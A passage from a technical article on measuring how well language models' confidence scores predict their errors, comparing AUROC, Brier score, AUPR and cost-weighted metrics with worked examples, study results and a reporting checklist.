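In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) report both metrics for a different training method. They sampled solutions to mathematics problems and trained each model to reproduce the correct ones. They also trained it on both correct and incorrect solutions to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution was correct. They took the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the model's confidence.

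| Model | Accuracy after | AUROC before and after | Brier before and after | Constant after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B | 3% | 0.525, 0.573 | 0.740, 0.800 | 0.032 |
| Llama-3, 3B | 9% | 0.555, 0.568 | 0.216, 0.097 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 14% | 0.544, 0.595 | 0.368, 0.298 | 0.123 |
| Qwen-3, 1.7B | 42% | 0.408, 0.637 | 0.255, 0.323 | 0.244 |
| Qwen-3, 4B | 44% | 0.676, 0.835 | 0.232, 0.193 | 0.246 |
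| Qwen-3, 8B | 50% | 0.727, 0.797 | 0.259, 0.206 | 0.250 |

AUROC rose for all six models, but the Brier score improved for only four. Accuracy changed by less than four percentage points for each model, so changes in the error rate explain little of the change in either score. The models may still have made different mistakes after training, which makes small changes in AUROC hard to interpret.

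The 3B Llama model had by far the largest improvement in Brier score, but its AUROC rose by only 0.013. Training mainly lowered its confidence, which improves the Brier score a lot when more than 90% of the answers are wrong. Its Brier score was still slightly worse than a constant confidence would give.

The 1.7B Qwen model changed in the opposite way. Before training, it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Afterwards, its confidence was moderately informative, but its Brier score got worse because ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.297. Temperature scaling brought ECE down to 0.079, so most of the added miscalibration was easy to correct. Only the two larger Qwen models finished with both a higher AUROC and a better Brier score than the constant prediction.

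Training the 4B Qwen model only on correct solutions, a common method called STaR, raised its AUROC from 0.676 to 0.765 but worsened its Brier score from 0.232 to 0.283. A developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed the damage to calibration.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* trained models on trivia questions with a simpler reward. A model answered a question and was asked separately whether it knew the answer. It earned one point if its answer was right and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether the answer was right. Training made small random changes to the model's weights, tested the altered copies, and moved the weights towards the copies that earned the most points.

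The study measured discrimination from these yes-or-no replies by applying the formula for d' to how often a model claimed to know the answers it got right and how often it claimed to know those it got wrong. A result of 0 means no discrimination. For Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the result rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell slightly, from 43% to 42%, so the improvement didn't come from answering more questions correctly. For the 3B model, the result rose from 0.29 to 1.02, but accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, so the before-and-after comparison separates discrimination from accuracy less clearly.

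The same test gave 0.94 for GPT 5.2, 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's claims matched its results on 91% of the questions, but claiming to know every answer would have matched on 93%. The published rates imply that it claimed to know the answers to 88% of the questions it got wrong. The small trained Qwen model scored about as well as GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this test, but the comparison favours it. The two larger models got 85% and 93% of the questions right, and their few errors were probably harder to recognise.

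## Which metric should decide for a given use?

Orderings A and B have the same AUROC and Brier score, but many users would have good reason to prefer one over the other, depending on how they will use the confidence scores.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, choose metrics by asking whether decisions compete for a fixed budget and whether the threshold is known in advance. If a reviewer can check only 30 answers a day, flagging one answer means leaving out another, so only the ranking matters. If the system can decide about each answer separately, the values of the confidences matter too. For error prediction, their scheme leads to roughly these choices:

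| Use | Known budget, share or cost | Unknown budget, share or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a limited number of answers | Share of errors found within the budget | AUPR-Error for small budgets, AUROC if any budget is possible |
| Accepting a set share of answers automatically | Error rate among accepted answers | AUPR-Success for small shares, AUROC if any share is possible |
| Weighing the costs of mistakes for each answer | Average loss at those costs | Average loss over the plausible costs, or the Brier score if all costs are equally plausible |

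### A limited number of reviews

Ordering A is better for a reviewer who can check only three of the ten answers, and ordering B is better for one who can check five. AUPR-Error is higher for A, so the second reviewer would choose the wrong ordering by relying on it. When the number of answers a reviewer can check is known, the share of all errors found in those checks is a better metric.

If the budget is uncertain, an evaluator can average the same measure over the likely range. For budgets of two, three or four answers, a reviewer finds 56% of the errors on average with A and 33% with B. A and B tie when the average covers every budget from zero to all ten answers, which is why AUROC can't distinguish them.

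AUPR-Error suits small budgets except when several groups of people must benefit equally from a scarce resource. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC in that case, because AUPR can favour the group with more positives. A team reviewing answers in several languages could also measure the share of errors found in each language.

### Accepting answers without review

When a system automatically accepts its most confident answers, the error rate at the planned coverage is a better guide than AUPR-Success. AUPR-Success favours B, and if the system accepts the most confident half of the answers, B lets through no errors and A lets through one. But at 70% coverage, B lets through two errors and A lets through one.

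Some operators start from a maximum error rate instead. With a limit of 10%, they could accept two answers under A and five under B. With a limit of 20%, they could accept seven under A and six under B. On real data, they would have to choose the threshold using a separate set of answers and allow for sampling error.

### Weighing the costs of mistakes

Suppose accepting a wrong answer incurs a loss of t, rejecting a right one incurs a loss of 1 − t, and the other outcomes incur no loss. If t is 0.8, accepting a wrong answer is four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

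If an answer has probability q of being right, accepting it has an expected loss of (1 − q)t and rejecting it has an expected loss of q(1 − t). Accepting has the lower expected loss when q is greater than t, so someone who treats confidence as a probability should accept an answer when its confidence is at least t.

Now let t take every value from 0 to 1 with equal weight, and consider one answer with confidence c:

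- If the answer is wrong, the system accepts it whenever t is at most c, and pays t. The average cost is the integral of t from 0 to c, which is c²/2.
- If the answer is right, the system rejects it whenever t is above c, and pays 1 − t. The average cost is the integral of 1 − t from c to 1, which is (1 − c)²/2.

Both results are half the squared difference between the confidence and the correctness label, so the average loss over all the answers is half the Brier score.

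*Threshold Choice Methods* obtains the full Brier score by doubling both costs, and *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) also gives the Brier score as twice the average loss. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two, which changes the size of the loss but not the ranking of models.

The average hides large differences between A and B at particular costs:

| t | Loss per answer, A | Loss per answer, B |
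|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 0.093 | 0.093 |

Calibration matters here because the threshold is a confidence value. If we compress A's confidences into the range 0.95 to 0.995, all ten answers pass a threshold of 0.8, and the loss rises from 0.16 to 0.24.

Calibration matters less to operators who choose what share of answers to flag. *Threshold Choice Methods* compares a naive Bayes classifier with a decision tree on an ordinary two-class task. Naive Bayes had the better AUROC (0.79 against 0.67) but the worse Brier score (0.33 against 0.24). Its average loss was higher when the threshold was set equal to the cost (0.328 against 0.231), but lower when the cost determined the share of cases assigned to one class (0.188 against 0.248). When the share is set this way, average loss depends only on AUROC and the balance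 of the classes, so AUROC is the right metric for operators who will choose the share to flag in this way.

### Using only the costs that apply

Weighting every threshold t equally is often unrealistic. Half of the range, from 0 to 0.5, describes users for whom rejecting a right answer is worse than accepting an error, and few hospitals would fit that description. Assel and two colleagues objected similarly to the Brier score in 2017, arguing that it gives weight to relative harms no clinician would consider plausible.

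Flores and colleagues respond by averaging over a plausible range only, from a to b. They first clip the confidences, replacing any below a with a and any above b with b. This loses nothing, because a confidence outside the range leads to the same decision at every cost within it. With the factor of two restored, the formula is

average loss = (D − D₀) / (2(b − a))

where D is the mean squared difference between the clipped confidences and the correctness labels, and D₀ is the same quantity for perfect confidences of 0 and 1 after clipping. For t between 0.7 and 0.9, the average loss is 0.139 for A and 0.064 for B, so the tie disappears.

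Restricting the range of thresholds can also reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues compared four models that predict breast cancer, for use in deciding who should take a preventive drug. Recommended thresholds for treatment ran from a risk of 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had tuned for a threshold of 2%, had the worst Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the lowest average loss within the recommended range. The rankings differed because the full Brier score depends almost entirely on thresholds that no doctor would use.

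When the cost is known exactly, the loss at that cost should decide, and the losses at other costs are irrelevant.

When users have different costs, a plot of the loss at each cost is more useful than an average. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) calls this plot a Brier curve. Apart from the scale, it is the same as the Murphy diagram that Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend. Plotting it beside the lowest loss achievable with any threshold shows the costs at which poor calibration adds the most loss. That lowest loss is optimistic, because nobody knows the best threshold in advance. Lane notes that a system can also combine classifiers, using the best one for each range of costs.

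### Errors that do unequal harm

So far, every accepted error has counted as equally harmful. In practice, a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong film date. AUROC, AUPR and the Brier score don't reflect this difference, because both errors have a correctness label of 0. Swapping the confidences of two wrong answers leaves all three metrics unchanged, even if the more harmful error now has the higher confidence.

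*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer. Language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. On the resulting scale, a right answer is worth 1, the median penalty is 2 and the largest is about 105. For 1,500 of the questions, the penalties had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human judgments, so they are informative but rough.

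UtilityAUC keeps a system's most confident responses, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the resulting value over every possible cut-off. The average is then rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best.

AURC and UtilityAUC can provably rank two systems in opposite orders. For example, suppose two systems each answer ten questions and differ on only two. Both systems have their third-highest confidence on a question where an error does 1 unit of harm, and their eighth-highest on a question where an error does much more. Of these two questions, the first system gets only the third-ranked one right, and the second system gets only the eighth-ranked one right.

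The first system scores better on AURC because its error has lower confidence. If both systems output the same confidence values, the first also scores better on AUROC, both AUPRs and the Brier score. But the second system scores better on UtilityAUC if the more harmful error has a penalty above 5.

Multiplying each error in AURC by its cost doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example from Lei and colleagues, one answer has a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1, and another has a 90% chance and an error cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.09 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Because the weighted metric ignores the value of right answers, its score is better when the first answer is accepted before the second, even though the first is probably wrong.

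If an error costs L and an unnecessary refusal costs R, a system should answer an answerable question when its probability of being right is at least

(L − R) / (1 + L)

With the benchmark's main setting, R = 2, this threshold is 0.86 for an error cost of 20 and 0.97 for the largest cost. Ranking answers well by confidence is not enough to apply the rule, because each question has its own threshold and the system needs a real probability to compare with it. At the median cost of 2, the threshold is 0, so the system should answer even if it is almost certainly wrong. That would be a strange policy for many uses, and it shows how much the rule depends on the assumed cost of refusing. The ranking of models was fairly stable for values of R from 0.5 to 4 but changed substantially at 16 and above.

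Among 20 language models tested with extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol got the most answerable questions right, 75%, but had a UtilityAUC of 0.730. Gemini 3.6 Flash got 62% of them right and had the highest UtilityAUC, 0.823. Models should have refused half of all the questions, and Gemini refused 92% of that half, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%. This comparison used only the decision to answer or refuse, so it is weak evidence about graded confidence. In a smaller test, adding the models' stated confidence raised UtilityAUC in every comparison, by about 0.03 to 0.065.

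### One score or several?

To rank methods, Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC, a single score that combines accuracy with the quality of the confidence ranking. In their tests on CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had the better AURC, 0.067 against 0.073 for ConfidNet. Traub and colleagues prefer AUGRC for the same purpose. Both groups accept that a particular application may need a measure at its own threshold or over a limited range of coverages.

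*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* instead measures only ranking. This makes sense for comparing raw signals with arbitrary scales, but once someone turns a signal into a probability for users, its calibration also needs testing.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score beside its main score, and want reviewers to treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Flores and colleagues object that AUROC and ECE have no common scale, so a reader can't tell whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in the other. They prefer to split a proper score into calibration and discrimination, which puts both in the same units.

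Reporting accuracy and AUROC separately seems best for published evaluations, whose readers will have different uses. This loses little information, because anyone can calculate AUGRC from the two. A single score is necessary only when someone has to pick a winner, and that person should choose the score before seeing the results.

### A reporting checklist

- **Answers:** the model's accuracy, the number of errors and the method of grading.
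- **Confidence:** its source, the exact prompt if there was one, and the numerical precision. Jaeger and colleagues found that 32-bit rounding turned many high softmax probabilities into ties at 1. For one classifier on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.859 at 32 bits and 0.949 at 64 bits.
- **Ranking:** AUROC, plus AUPR-Error or AUPR-Success if one end of the ranking matters more, with base values, intervals and the method of calculating AUPR.
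- **Probabilities:** the version of the Brier score, the Brier skill score and a separate measure of calibration, with the data used for any recalibration.
- **Intended use:** errors found within the review budget, the error rate at the planned coverage, or the loss at the expected costs.
- **Harm:** the most confident errors, with a note of any that would be especially harmful.
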